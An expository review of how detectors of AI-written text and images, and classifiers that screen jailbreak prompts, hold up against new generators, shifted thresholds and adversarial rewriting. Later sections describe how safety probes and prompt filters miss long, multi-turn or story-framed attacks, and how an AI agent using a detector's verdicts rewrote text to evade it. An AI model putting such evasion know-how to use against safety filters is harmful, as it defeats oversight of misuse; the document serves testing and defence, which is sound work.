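The training data appears to determine which LLM is hard to detect, but the two detectors also use different algorithms, so the data may not be the only cause. The 3.42% miss rate is also much less impressive given that the same detector wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%) on COLING's own test data. Flagging 74% of all texts at random would miss only 26% of the AI ones. The PAN detector wrongly flagged 6% of human texts in its own test, so the two miss rates are not comparable.

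Figures for the same detector are easier to compare because its threshold doesn't change. The PAN detector missed 0.43% of Gemini's texts and 23.25% of GPT-5.2's. Its makers could not have predicted the higher miss rate on GPT-5.2 from good results on Gemini and DeepSeek.

In *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) divided 20 LLMs from the MAGE benchmark into seven families, trained detectors on six and tested them on the seventh. Half of the texts were written by humans. A standard BERT detector's accuracy ranged from 60.9% on the FLAN-T5 family to 96.7% on EleutherAI's models. Pu and colleagues also designed a detector meant to separate general signs of AI writing from signs of a particular generator. Its accuracy ranged from 68.9% on FLAN-T5, 8 points higher than BERT's, to 97.2% on EleutherAI's models, half a point higher.

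FLAN-T5 was the hardest family for all eight detection methods compared, including three that don't train on examples of AI text, so its texts may be inherently hard to detect. Training a detector on FLAN-T5 and testing it on the same family would help to settle this. Without that result, the 60.9% could reflect a failure of transfer, a property of the texts, or both.

The three studies do not contradict each other. Baidya and colleagues report the most favourable figures, but they also tested the smallest change. They changed the LLM, kept the questions and human answers, and used a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. The other two studies kept the threshold fixed, and Pu and colleagues covered a wider range of LLMs, including some that only continue a text.

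### What might predict a hard generator

Baidya and colleagues tested whether new LLMs are harder to detect the more they differ from familiar ones. If so, a detector's maker could estimate the difficulty from a few generated texts. The researchers used a DeBERTa model's internal representation of each text to measure how far each new LLM was from ChatGPT, then compared that distance with the drop in AUROC. They expected larger drops at greater distances, but all six correlations were negative. The two Qwen models were closest to ChatGPT but caused some of the largest drops. Only one correlation was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that similar LLMs are harder to detect. It does count against using such a distance to decide that a detector will work on a new LLM.

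An LLM's family is also an unreliable guide to whether a classifier will work on its text. Baidya and colleagues trained simple classifiers on numerical summaries of the texts. One trained on Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.992 on Llama 2 but 0.818 on Llama 3.1. Another, trained on one Qwen 2.5 model, had an AUROC of 0.941 on a smaller Qwen 2.5 model, so classifiers may transfer better within a version than between versions of the same family.

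Training on more generators does help. Pu and colleagues kept the training set at 12,000 texts and drew them from two, three, four or five families:

| Detector and test family | Two families | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, tested on OPT | 72.8% | 73.1% | 76.7% | 78.1% |
| Pu and colleagues' detector, tested on OPT | 73.1% | 73.9% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| BERT, tested on FLAN-T5 | 51.2% | 52.9% | 55.0% | 58.1% |
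| Pu and colleagues' detector, tested on FLAN-T5 | 54.7% | 57.0% | 61.1% | 64.5% |

Since the number of texts stayed the same, the improvement came from the variety of generators. With two families, Pu and colleagues' design was barely better than BERT on OPT, but with five it was ahead by 5 points. Some other methods improved little or not at all. Even with five families, the best accuracy on FLAN-T5 was 64.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

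The improvement fits the earlier example with M and T, where adding a second generator raised recall on an unseen generator before any mining.

### Image generators

Image detectors face a similar problem when generators change design. Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion use a type of network called a U-Net to turn random noise into a picture step by step. Stable Diffusion 3.5 replaces the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs. In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained five detectors on art from the older design and tested them on 10,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They based the prompts on human artworks in ten styles, much as Emi and Spero base a synthetic mirror on a human text.

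The detectors did well on the familiar generators but mistook many of the new images for human art. Their false positives on human art stayed low, so mining human work for hard negatives would have revealed little of the problem, as with Pangram's misses on RAID. People can evade such a detector without trying, just by switching to a newer tool.

*SimLBR*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, describes a training method aimed at this problem. The method blends part of a fake image's numerical representation into a real image's and labels the result as fake. These blends are in effect hard positives, and the detector has to draw a tight boundary around real images to classify them correctly.

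The researchers tested it on two benchmarks, each with training images from a single type of generator. In AIGC, the training images come from a GAN, a generator that learns by trying to fool a second network. In GenImage, they come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table separates test generators of a similar design from those of a different design:

| Benchmark and test generators | Accuracy without blending | Accuracy with blending |
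|---|---|---|
| GenImage, similar design | 94.4% | 95.5% |
| GenImage, different design | 77.7% | 88.0% |
| AIGC, similar design | 85.6% | 91.5% |
| AIGC, different design | 73.3% | 86.0% |

The method improved results by about one point on similar generators in GenImage and by ten points on generators with different designs. A builder who tested only on the similar ones might have dropped it. Results on familiar generators can therefore make a method look worse than it is, as well as better. The benefit also depends on the pretrained network that supplies the representations, and was smaller with an older version of that network.

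Image tests also need to hold the file format fixed. On one benchmark in the same study, the accuracy of a detector called AIDE fell from 92.8% on the original images to 75.5% after light JPEG compression, while that of *SimLBR*'s detector fell from 88.4% to 86.0%. If a tester saved one generator's images as JPEGs and another's in their original format, a drop caused by compression could look like a failure on a new generator.

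Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium came out in 2024, so none of these results shows how image detectors handle generators released in late 2026.

### LLMs released in late 2026

For text, more recent tests exist. Rajendhran and colleagues gave 250 writing prompts to four LLMs that came out after they had finished collecting their training data in June 2026. They ran Pangram 4 and their own detector, ProseLens, on the resulting stories:

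| LLM | Caught by Pangram 4 | Caught by ProseLens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.2% | 41.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.2% | 17.2% |

Results on public benchmarks did not predict how well ProseLens and Pangram 4 would detect stories by the two Claude models. ProseLens had caught slightly more AI texts than Pangram on the benchmarks, but it missed most of the Claude stories, while Pangram caught nearly all of them.

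The comparison can't isolate the effect of training Pangram on hard negatives, and Pangram's makers may have added text by some of these LLMs to its training data before the test. Still, the result is good evidence that a detector can keep up with new LLMs on short stories. The tests by Desai and colleagues, in which Pangram 4.1 did well overall, also include LLMs released as late as October 2026.

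Results are less favourable for mathematical writing. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, removed single passages from scientific papers written before ChatGPT and had LLMs fill the gaps in the paper's style. Given the PDF text, Pangram 4 detected 69.4% of the ordinary prose passages but only 32.4% of the proofs written by five leading LLMs. Pangram's makers exclude mathematical prompts from their own evaluation.

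Huang and colleagues' own text detector, trained on this kind of writing, caught 87.7% of the proofs while flagging 0.1% of human passages. A detector that does well on an LLM's stories may do badly on its scientific writing, as with GPT 5.4's abstracts, so testing it on one kind of writing from each LLM is not enough.

Another option is to replace the detector as well. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested how well LLMs from three generations identified text by LLMs from the same generations. The detector's generation mattered more than the writer's. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was 99.2% accurate on average, while the older Qwen2-72B scored 48.5%, about the same as guessing. LLMs from the middle generation were about 62% accurate on text by their own and the older generation, and 58% on text by the newest. The best current LLM might therefore help to detect text by the next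 one, but its success wouldn't show that a particular trained classifier generalises.

### Counting generators instead of texts

A test on 10,000 texts by one new LLM measures a detector's recall on that LLM precisely but gives little evidence about its recall on the next one. To estimate how often the detector will fail on new generators, the tester needs a sample of generators, each counted once as a pass or a failure by a standard chosen beforehand, such as 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

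The reasoning behind the rule of three then applies, though small samples need the exact formula. If a detector passes on all n generators in a random sample, the highest share p of generators on which it could plausibly fail, at 95% confidence, is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a detector passes on all seven new LLMs tested, p, the upper limit on the share of new LLMs it fails on, is 35%, so it could still fail on about one in three. If it fails on one of the seven, the limit rises to 52%. A limit of 5% requires 59 passes and no failures. Pangram's makers reported results for 26 LLMs. Even if all 26 had been new to Pangram 4 and had counted as passes, the limit would have been 11%.

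The formula also assumes that the generators are independent, but many are not. Xia and colleagues' seven LLMs include three versions of Qwen 2.5, and their DeepSeek model is a version of Llama retrained on DeepSeek's output. A detector that passes on one Qwen model will probably pass on the others. If the three Qwen models count as one generator, and DeepSeek and Llama as another, there are only four independent generators, and the limit after four passes is 53%.

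Treating relatives as identical goes too far, as the differences between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 show. Survey researchers have a correction for cases in between. If n generators come in families of m, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent generators. With 60 LLMs in families of four and a correlation of 0.5, the sample is worth only 24, and 60 passes leave a limit of about 12% instead of 5%. Nobody has measured ρ well for AI-text detectors, so a careful tester would report the result for several values.

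Full scores keep information that pass and fail discard. In Pu and colleagues' results, BERT's accuracy on the seven families averaged 84.3%, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points. Most families had about 18,000 test texts, enough to measure accuracy on each of them to within a point. But if accuracy varies between families in a roughly bell-shaped way, the 95% range for an eighth family runs from about 51% to 100%. More texts from the same seven families would hardly narrow that range.

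By the same figures, testing more families improves the estimate of average accuracy more than adding texts from each family. With 200 texts from each of seven families, the average has a standard error of about 4.9 points. Using all of the roughly 136,000 texts reduces it only to 4.8, while spreading the original 1,400 texts over 28 families, at 50 texts each, would reduce it to about 2.6. Fifty texts are too few to judge any one family precisely, but they are enough to reveal a collapse in recall. The tester can then generate more texts from the families where recall looks low.

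## How thresholds change the verdict

A standard such as 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate doesn't specify how the tester sets the threshold, and that choice can decide whether a detector passes. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.999 for a detector on human and AI-written paragraphs of scientific prose. With an AUROC that high, some threshold must catch at least 90% of the AI texts while flagging only 1% of the human ones, so the detector could have met the standard. But they had fixed the threshold beforehand on data from the training sources, and at that threshold the detector wrongly flagged 10.6% of the human paragraphs.

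### Three kinds of threshold

A carried-over threshold is one that the builder sets on data from the training sources and keeps for the new source. Testing with it gives the error rates a user would get by applying the classifier without adjusting it. If those rates are bad, either the classifier ranks the new examples poorly or the threshold no longer fits, and AUROC can help tell which.

Testers can reset the threshold using known negatives or unlabelled examples from the new source. They can then claim that the classifier works for anyone who first collects a similar amount of such material. They have to measure false positives on negatives that were not used to set the threshold.

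A test-chosen threshold is set using the labelled test examples. Published figures for recall at a fixed false-positive rate often use one, including Shen and colleagues' recall at a 1% rate on left-out domains. The tester finds the threshold that flags the chosen share of the test negatives, then measures recall at that threshold. The result measures how well the classifier ranks examples, but a user facing a new source can't find that threshold without labelled examples from it. The official ranking for the RAID benchmark sets a separate threshold for each subject area, so that every detector flags exactly 5% of the human texts in each. A detector that wrongly flags far more poems than news articles at any single threshold would therefore show a 5% false-positive rate for both.

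*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) allows a direct comparison, because its researchers scored the same detectors in two ways. They took carried-over thresholds from a collection called GEN, aiming for 5% false positives, and applied them to two other collections, HART and DetectRL-X. They also measured recall with test-chosen thresholds. The detectors need no labelled training examples, since they judge a text by how well language models predict its words. CPD is the researchers' own method:

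| Detector and test data | Recall, test-chosen threshold | Recall, carried-over threshold | False positives, carried-over threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, HART | 85.8% | 86.4% | 6.6% |
| Binoculars, DetectRL-X | 9.2% | 57.1% | 30.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, HART | 84.3% | 83.0% | 3.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, DetectRL-X | 15.7% | 49.2% | 24.9% |
| CPD, HART | 93.0% | 91.7% | 3.5% |
| CPD, DetectRL-X | 65.6% | 70.4% | 7.0% |

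On HART, the source of the threshold hardly matters. On DetectRL-X, a tester who required 50% recall would pass Binoculars with the carried-over threshold but fail it with the threshold chosen on the test data. A tester who required a false positive rate below 10% would fail it with the carried-over threshold and pass it with the other.

### One threshold for every source

*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026), a study from May, used carried-over thresholds throughout. Its researchers trained detectors on HC3 Plus, an extended version of HC3. For each detector, they chose the threshold with the best balanced accuracy on held-out HC3 Plus data and kept it for every other test. These are the results for their best detector:

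| Test data | Human texts flagged | AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| HC3 Plus, questions and answers | 0.6% | 99.9% |
| HC3 Plus, summaries, translations and paraphrases | 18.2% | 91.9% |
| M4 (five subject areas, eight generators) | 18.6% | 90.6% |
| AI-Text-Detection-Pile | 44.5% | 88.2% |

Recall stayed close to 90% while the false-positive rate rose from 0.6% to 44.5%, so a tester who looked only at recall would have concluded that the detector generalises. A better threshold could not have eliminated all the errors on the last collection, where AUROC was only 0.815. A reset threshold could have separated the classes better on M4, where AUROC was 0.944.

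The study also found a trade-off between sparing human writers and covering many generators. Two of its detectors, one built on BERT and the other on DeBERTa, caught nearly all of ChatGPT's texts in M4 but differed greatly on everything else:

| Texts in M4 | Flagged by the BERT detector | Flagged by the DeBERTa detector |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 7.1% | 30.6% |
| ChatGPT | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Dolly 2 | 48.8% | 69.8% |
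| BLOOMZ | 29.8% | 79.8% |
| LLaMA | 12.8% | 95.2% |

The two detectors may differ in how well they rank texts, in where their thresholds fall, or in both. Lowering the BERT detector's threshold would catch more of LLaMA's texts but also flag more human ones. The study doesn't compare the two at the same false-positive rate, so it can't show which is better at telling human from AI text.

Even changing the random seed shifted the trade-off between recognising human texts and detecting machine-generated ones. Across five seeds, the standard deviation was 1.0 points for the best design's balanced accuracy on M4 and 4.6 points for the share of human texts it correctly classified as human.

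The May study attributes much of its detectors' transfer to 30 measured features of style, such as readability. In their follow-up, Mady and colleagues trained on four collections and found that these features didn't improve results on familiar data and usually made them worse on unfamiliar data. The wider training data probably helped more. The May detector flagged 24.4% of the human scientific paragraphs, while the later one flagged 10.6%.

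### Resetting the threshold

Collecting negatives from the new source can bring false positives back down, but it usually lowers recall. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested filters that detect jailbreaks from an LLM's internal activity. They set thresholds for 5% false positives on 200 instructions from a curated dataset, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. One filter, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of those prompts, depending on the LLM.

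Resetting MTK's threshold on about 1,000 real users' prompts gave it a false-positive rate of between 3.2% and 5.4% on other such prompts. With Llama 2, the new threshold reduced average recall over twelve families of attack from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the original recall had depended on a threshold so low that it also flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts.

Recall on a single family can also change abruptly with a small adjustment to the threshold. One family adds a carefully chosen string of characters to a harmful request. With Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of these attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them when it flagged 7.6%. A tester who reports recall at only one threshold would miss this change.

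The number of negatives limits how precisely a tester can set the threshold. With 1,000 independent negatives and a target of 1%, the true false-positive rate will usually fall between about 0.5% and 1.7%. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for thresholds set on safe examples alone, and notes that the guarantee does not limit misses.

The guarantee also holds only for negatives like those used to set the threshold. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a filter for AI agents' replies raised no false alarms on 192 harmless replies used to set its threshold. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate should have been below about 1.6%. On replies to new request templates in new formats, the rate was 7.8% for one LLM and 35.9% for another.

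A change in text length can have the same effect. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) set thresholds for 5% false positives on texts of 200 tokens and applied them to texts of 10 tokens. Binoculars then flagged 29% of human texts, while a simpler detector flagged 1%. Setting a separate threshold for each length kept the average false positive rate at 5%, but none of the detectors reached 80% recall at any length up to 200 tokens.

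Security companies often set thresholds on negatives because attacks change faster than harmless traffic. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method from Cisco that ties a classifier's scores to false-positive rates on harmless samples, so a score keeps its meaning after retraining. The approach suits AI-text detection less well because human writing changes too.

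Unlabelled material is easier to collect but requires stronger assumptions. *CyberCane* (2026), which presents a phishing detector, assumes that the scores of incoming mail form two groups and treats the lower-scoring group as legitimate. It sets thresholds to flag 1% of that group. On one collection of emails, this kept the CyberCane detector within the 1% target, but the conventionally trained detectors used for comparison still flagged 5% to 10% of legitimate mail.

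### What a higher false-positive rate means in use

Suppose a filter with 90% recall screens 10,000 prompts, of which 2% are malicious. It catches 180 of the 200 malicious prompts. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 98 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so about 65% of its flags are correct. If the false-positive rate rises to 10% on a new source, it flags 980 harmless prompts, and only about 16% of its flags are correct. Reviewers then have to check 1,160 flags instead of 278 to find the same 180 malicious prompts.

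A test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts would hide this problem, because 90% of the flags would be correct even at the 10% rate. Testers should therefore calculate the share of flags that are correct using the proportion of malicious prompts they expect in use.

### How Google DeepMind weighs errors

The rarity of attacks influenced how Google DeepMind set thresholds for classifiers that screen prompts to its Gemini LLM. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes, small classifiers that read an LLM's activations, which they trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For each probe, they chose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of its error rates on validation data:

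Σ(weight × error rate) / Σ(weight)

The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives, so one extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues reason that attacks are rare and that a filter should almost never interrupt ordinary users. They accept occasional false alarms on their hard negatives, which are harmless questions about security, such as how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach.

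According to their list of datasets, the validation data contained only short attacks and ordinary short prompts. The weight of 2 therefore affected how finished probes were scored but not which threshold was chosen. The threshold was carried over for every other kind of prompt, including multi-turn conversations and long prompts.

The table compares a standard attention probe with the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study. The last column shows the selected design when they gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5:

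| Error | Attention probe | Selected probe | Selected probe, misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Short hard negatives | 10.1% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Hard negatives with several turns | 3.3% | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short attacks | 10.0% | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Long attacks | 87.9% | 3.0% | 10.0% |
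| Attacks with several turns | 35.9% | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 43.4% | 42.5% | 69.6% |

The attention probe did well on short prompts but missed 87.9% of long attacks. It averages over the whole prompt, so in long prompts up to a million tokens of computer code dilute the signal from a single request. When Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum, the probe missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts, probably because a harmless prompt with so many tokens has more chances to score high. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average, which largely avoids both problems.

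Giving missed attacks less weight reduced false alarms on ordinary short prompts from 0.7% to 0.2% but nearly doubled the share of short attacks missed. The weights also determined which of 100 random seeds the researchers kept, so the threshold may not explain the whole change. Either set of weights could suit some companies, so a tester needs the separate error rates as well as the weighted score.

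### Reporting error rates separately

The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of short hard negatives. If 1% of a company's harmless prompts resemble attacks, its overall false-positive rate is about 0.8%. For a security firm where half do, the rate is 3.7%. Because a combined figure is right for only one mix of prompts, reporting the two rates separately lets each company calculate its own overall rate.

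Separate rates are also needed to judge whether training on hard negatives helped. Extra weight on every negative acts like a higher threshold, so a retrained classifier can flag fewer hard negatives at the old threshold without ranking anything better. It can also rank attacks better but catch fewer of them, as Kale and Vishwanath's classifier did in new applications at its default threshold.

To separate the two effects, the tester can set each version's threshold so that it flags the same share of ordinary negatives, then compare recall and false positives on hard negatives. If the retrained version flags fewer hard negatives and catches as many positives, it is better at ranking positives above hard negatives. If its advantage disappears, the builder could have got the same result by raising the old version's threshold. The tester should also report results at the carried-over threshold,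 because users will get those results if nobody adjusts it.

All these rates belong in a table with one row per source, because averages across sources can hide opposite failures. In the May study, a plain RoBERTa detector flagged 51.6% of M4's human Wikipedia articles but none of its human scientific abstracts. A plain BERT detector flagged 41.5% of the abstracts but only 9.9% of the Wikipedia articles. On peer reviews, BERT flagged no human texts but missed half of the AI ones, its worst recall on any source.

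The tester should report the worst source separately, though luck partly determines which source that is. If a classifier's true false-positive rate is 1% on each of 20 sources, and the tester has 100 negatives from each, the highest measured rate will usually be 3% or more. Chance also affects rates measured on small sets of hard negatives. The Gemini probes' false-alarm rates on multi-turn hard negatives are all multiples of 1/61, so the test probably had 61 conversations. The selected probe's 11.5% would then be seven false alarms, and its true rate could be from about 5% to 22%. The tester should give the counts behind each rate and test the worst source again on fresh examples.

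## What adversarial tests add

A detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays may do far worse against a student who checks each draft with it before handing one in. In the earlier example with M and T, flagging every text with either feature catches 91% of the texts by generator B, but a user whose text is flagged can ask B for another. If the texts are independent, ten attempts give the user a 61% chance of getting at least one past the detector. The detector's recall on B's texts is still 91%, because that figure includes the flagged texts that the user never submits.

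Researchers disagree about whether training can stop people from evading detectors by rewriting AI text. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) argues that a detector trained on the output of some rewriting tools becomes robust to others, and even to an attack designed for that detector. Ren and colleagues argue that an evader can always beat a fixed detector if some way of rewriting AI text makes the detector classify it as human-written.

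### Four kinds of test

Adversarial tests differ in how freely the tester can respond to the classifier. In order of increasing strength, they are:

| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of altered inputs | The classifier copes with these alterations | It has a weakness to a known alteration |
| A family of attacks left out of training | Robustness carried over to this unfamiliar family | Training on other attacks did not cover this one |
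| An adaptive test with a stated budget and access | This search found no reliable evasion within its budget | Anyone with similar skill and resources could evade the classifier |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | Retraining stopped the next search or made it more expensive | Retraining did not prepare the classifier for the next attack |

The budget is the number of attempts or verdicts the tester may use. Access can mean seeing only verdicts, seeing scores as well, or having a copy of the classifier.

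A single successful attack refutes a claim of robustness if it meets two conditions. The altered input must still serve its original purpose, so an essay has to keep its meaning and a malicious prompt has to remain harmful. The attack must also work on fresh examples, because the best of many attempts succeeds partly by luck.

A failed search proves much less than a successful one. If 100 independent attempts fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the success rate of further attempts of the same kind. That limit doesn't apply to a different method, or to a tester who learns from each failure.

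### Altering human text too

*Triospect* (2026) describes a fixed set of 16,000 texts. Half are human-written, a quarter are AI-written, and a quarter are AI texts rewritten in one of six ways, including by hired editors and commercial tools. It splits the texts at random into development and test halves, so the test half contains no new kind of rewriting and is ordinary held-out data with harder examples.

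Some alterations are too weak to test much. When Baidya and colleagues had a small LLM lightly rewrite ChatGPT's answers, every detector's AUROC stayed the same or rose. They suggest the second LLM added its own recognisable patterns.

Average detection rates over several alterations can also mislead, because an evader will choose the alteration that works best. In tests by Rajendhran and colleagues, one detector caught 97.5% of AI texts with extra spaces but only 0.1% of those with invisible characters, at the same threshold. Its average detection rate over six alterations was about 71%.

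Most of these tests alter only the AI texts, although people also run their own writing through grammar checkers and paste in text with unusual characters. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors on two collections. Altering only the AI texts raised AUROC in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and alteration, but no significant gain remained when they altered the human texts as well.

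The clearest case was a simple detector that scores a text by how predictable its words are. Adding invisible characters to the AI texts raised its AUROC from 0.752 to 0.996. When the human texts contained the same characters, AUROC fell to 0.576. At a threshold set for 1% false positives, the detector flagged 98% of the altered human texts because it was reacting to the characters rather than to who wrote the text.

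Removing the characters before scoring brought the false-positive rate back to 1%. No similar clean-up works for synonym substitution, which cut the Binoculars detector's recall from 74% to 30%.

### Attacks left out of training

Masrour and colleagues surveyed 19 commercial and research tools that paraphrase or "humanize" text. They included rewritten text from only the best tools in their detector's training data, because using all the tools raised false positives too much. Rewritten text made up 0.68% of the data, and they repeated it 18 times to give it more influence.

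Both human and AI documents were rewritten and kept their original labels, so the rewriting tool's traces appeared under both labels. A classifier could not use those traces as a shortcut like the ones Karne found in prompt filters.

Masrour and colleagues report that training on rewritten text raised recall across rewriting tools, including some absent from training. For comparison, GPTZero's recall at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 99.7% on ordinary AI text to about 60% on rewritten text. Their result is good evidence that training on some tools can help with others on the market at the time. However, several of the tools are LLMs with special instructions, so an unseen tool may closely resemble one in the training data. The team also mined hard negatives afterwards, so it is difficult to say how much each step contributed.

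*Fight Poison with Poison* (Duan, Zhou and Li, 2026) presents REACT, a method for training a detector on as few as 32 examples. During training, an LLM keeps rewriting texts to fool the detector, and the detector learns from the results. Duan and colleagues then tested the trained detector against four fixed attacks: replacing words, paraphrasing, translating into German and back, and rewriting by a stronger LLM. On average, these attacks made the detector miss 10.0% of the AI texts it had originally caught. On RAID, the figure was 22.9%.

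None of the four attacks adapts to the finished detector. The measure also excludes false positives, so a detector that flagged every text would get a perfect 0%. Duan and colleagues label rewritten human text as AI during training, whereas Masrour and colleagues label it as human. A university that allows students to polish their own essays would need to know how often REACT flags them, which the attack results don't show.

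REACT transferred well to another dataset. After training on OUTFOX, it was 86.6% accurate on HC3, compared with 52.4% for an ordinary RoBERTa detector. Adversarial training alone doesn't explain the difference, since another adversarially trained detector, GREATER, was only 51.6% accurate. A third, RADAR, scored exactly 35.4% whatever the training set or random seed, which suggests a fault in that comparison. The HC3 texts were unaltered, so REACT's accuracy on them doesn't show whether it resists evasion.

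Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, tested both kinds of transfer. Their detectors sort texts into four classes, from purely human to fully AI-written, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers trained each detector with and without texts rewritten by a paraphrasing model called DIPPER. They then tested it on texts paraphrased by GPT-5.1, which they had kept out of training, and on ordinary texts by a different LLM:

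| Training texts | GPT-5.1 paraphrases, without DIPPER | GPT-5.1 paraphrases, with DIPPER | Other LLM, without DIPPER | Other LLM, with DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 86.9% | 93.9% | 90.6% |
| News, Claude | 49.0% | 81.3% | 90.0% | 90.8% |
| Stories, GPT-4o | 63.2% | 65.2% | 96.4% | 90.5% |
| Stories, Claude | 74.4% | 81.9% | 92.5% | 87.9% |
| Scientific papers, GPT-4o | 75.4% | 63.3% | 72.4% | 66.2% |
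| Scientific papers, Claude | 50.3% | 72.9% | 67.8% | 75.9% |

Training on DIPPER's output improved accuracy on the unseen paraphraser by 2 to 32 points in five of six cases. In the sixth, accuracy fell by 12 points on both the unseen paraphraser and unaltered papers, so the extra training had made that detector worse in general. This may be because it had only 204 human papers to learn from.

Accuracy on the other LLM fell in four of the six cases, so the abstract's claim of "consistent robustness gains and good cross-generator transferability" is too strong. Zhao and colleagues also paraphrased only the texts with AI involvement, in both training and testing, so their detectors may partly have learned that paraphrased text is never purely human.

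### What training on missed attacks gained

Builders of prompt filters can mine for attacks as well as for harmless prompts. In *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026) had an LLM generate malicious prompts, kept the ones that an open filter missed, and used them as examples for generating the next round. They call these missed attacks "hard negatives" because the filter scores them as negative, although they are positives.

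The first column of figures below gives the original filter's accuracy on the new prompts after ten rounds. The other two give the accuracy of retrained filters on a separate evaluation set, where the original filter scored 82.1%:

| How the new prompts were made | Original filter, new prompts | Retrained after 5 rounds | Retrained after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 93.5% | 81.1% | 92.8% |
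| Generation and paraphrasing | 66.2% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| Generation from missed attacks | 55.2% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Missed attacks and paraphrasing | 31.8% | 93.2% | 94.2% |

Mining produced prompts that were much better at evading the original filter, but training on them gave little lasting advantage over training on plainly generated prompts. The filter trained on missed attacks was 12.5 points ahead after five rounds but only about one point ahead after ten. Paraphrasing without mining did just as well.

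Most of the improvement came from fewer false positives. The original filter passed 70.4% of the harmless prompts in the evaluation set, while filters retrained with mined prompts passed about 90%. Recall rose by only 0.4 to 6.2 points, depending on the kind of attack, partly because it was already above 92%.

Chen and colleagues also altered the wording and format of the evaluation prompts. The original filter then passed only 27.6% of the harmless prompts, while the retrained filters again passed about 90%. But recall on most kinds of attack fell, sometimes by 10 points. Some rows of these breakdowns are identical even though the filters' overall accuracies differ, so some figures may be copying errors.

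Some of the evasive prompts may not have worked as attacks. In a first check, 65% of the generated prompts got the lowest possible score for drawing a harmful response from the target LLM. Chen and colleagues give two different cut-offs for discarding such prompts, and the lower one would discard none.

The mined attacks can't also be used to test the retrained filter. They were chosen because an earlier version missed them, so a later version will probably catch many of them even if it has just as many weaknesses overall. Holding some of them back from training doesn't solve this, because the filter has still learned from others made in the same way. An attacker would search for the new filter's own mistakes, so the tester has to search for them too.

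Chen and colleagues were right to keep their evaluation set out of the mining loop, but they report no new search against the retrained filters. They suggest that a filter trained on harder attacks may be more robust than the evaluation set can measure. That may be true, but nobody knows whether a new search would again reduce its accuracy to 32%.

### Attacks that respond to the detector

Masrour and colleagues ran an adaptive test, in which they trained a model to rewrite text to evade their detector, and found that the detector remained fairly robust. This was a stronger test than any fixed set, but it covered only one method of attack, and the detector's own developers carried it out.

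Ren and colleagues later succeeded against a newer version of Pangram by giving an AI coding agent access to Pangram's verdicts. The agent searched for ways to rewrite scientific abstracts generated by gpt-oss-120b, an open LLM. Pangram's recall fell from 96% on ordinary AI abstracts to 27% on the rewritten ones. The method also worked on abstracts the agent had not used in its search, and the researchers found that the rewrites generally kept the original content.

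This result shows that Pangram is not robust to a determined evader, at least for scientific abstracts. It doesn't contradict the earlier result, because one attack method can succeed even if another fails. Pangram's balanced accuracy of 63.5% on the rewritten texts implies that it classified all the human abstracts correctly, so a lower threshold might have caught some of the rewritten texts it missed.

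Ren and colleagues then simulated three rounds of attack and retraining with their own small detectors, which judge single sentences. Each new detector trained on the AI text from all earlier rounds, and the agent then searched for a way to evade it. In the last round, the retrained detector caught 49.2% of the AI sentences, while a detector using test-time adaptation, which also learns from unlabelled submissions, caught 99%. Judging by their balanced accuracies, both detectors wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences, so the adapted detector caught more AI text without flagging noticeably more human text.

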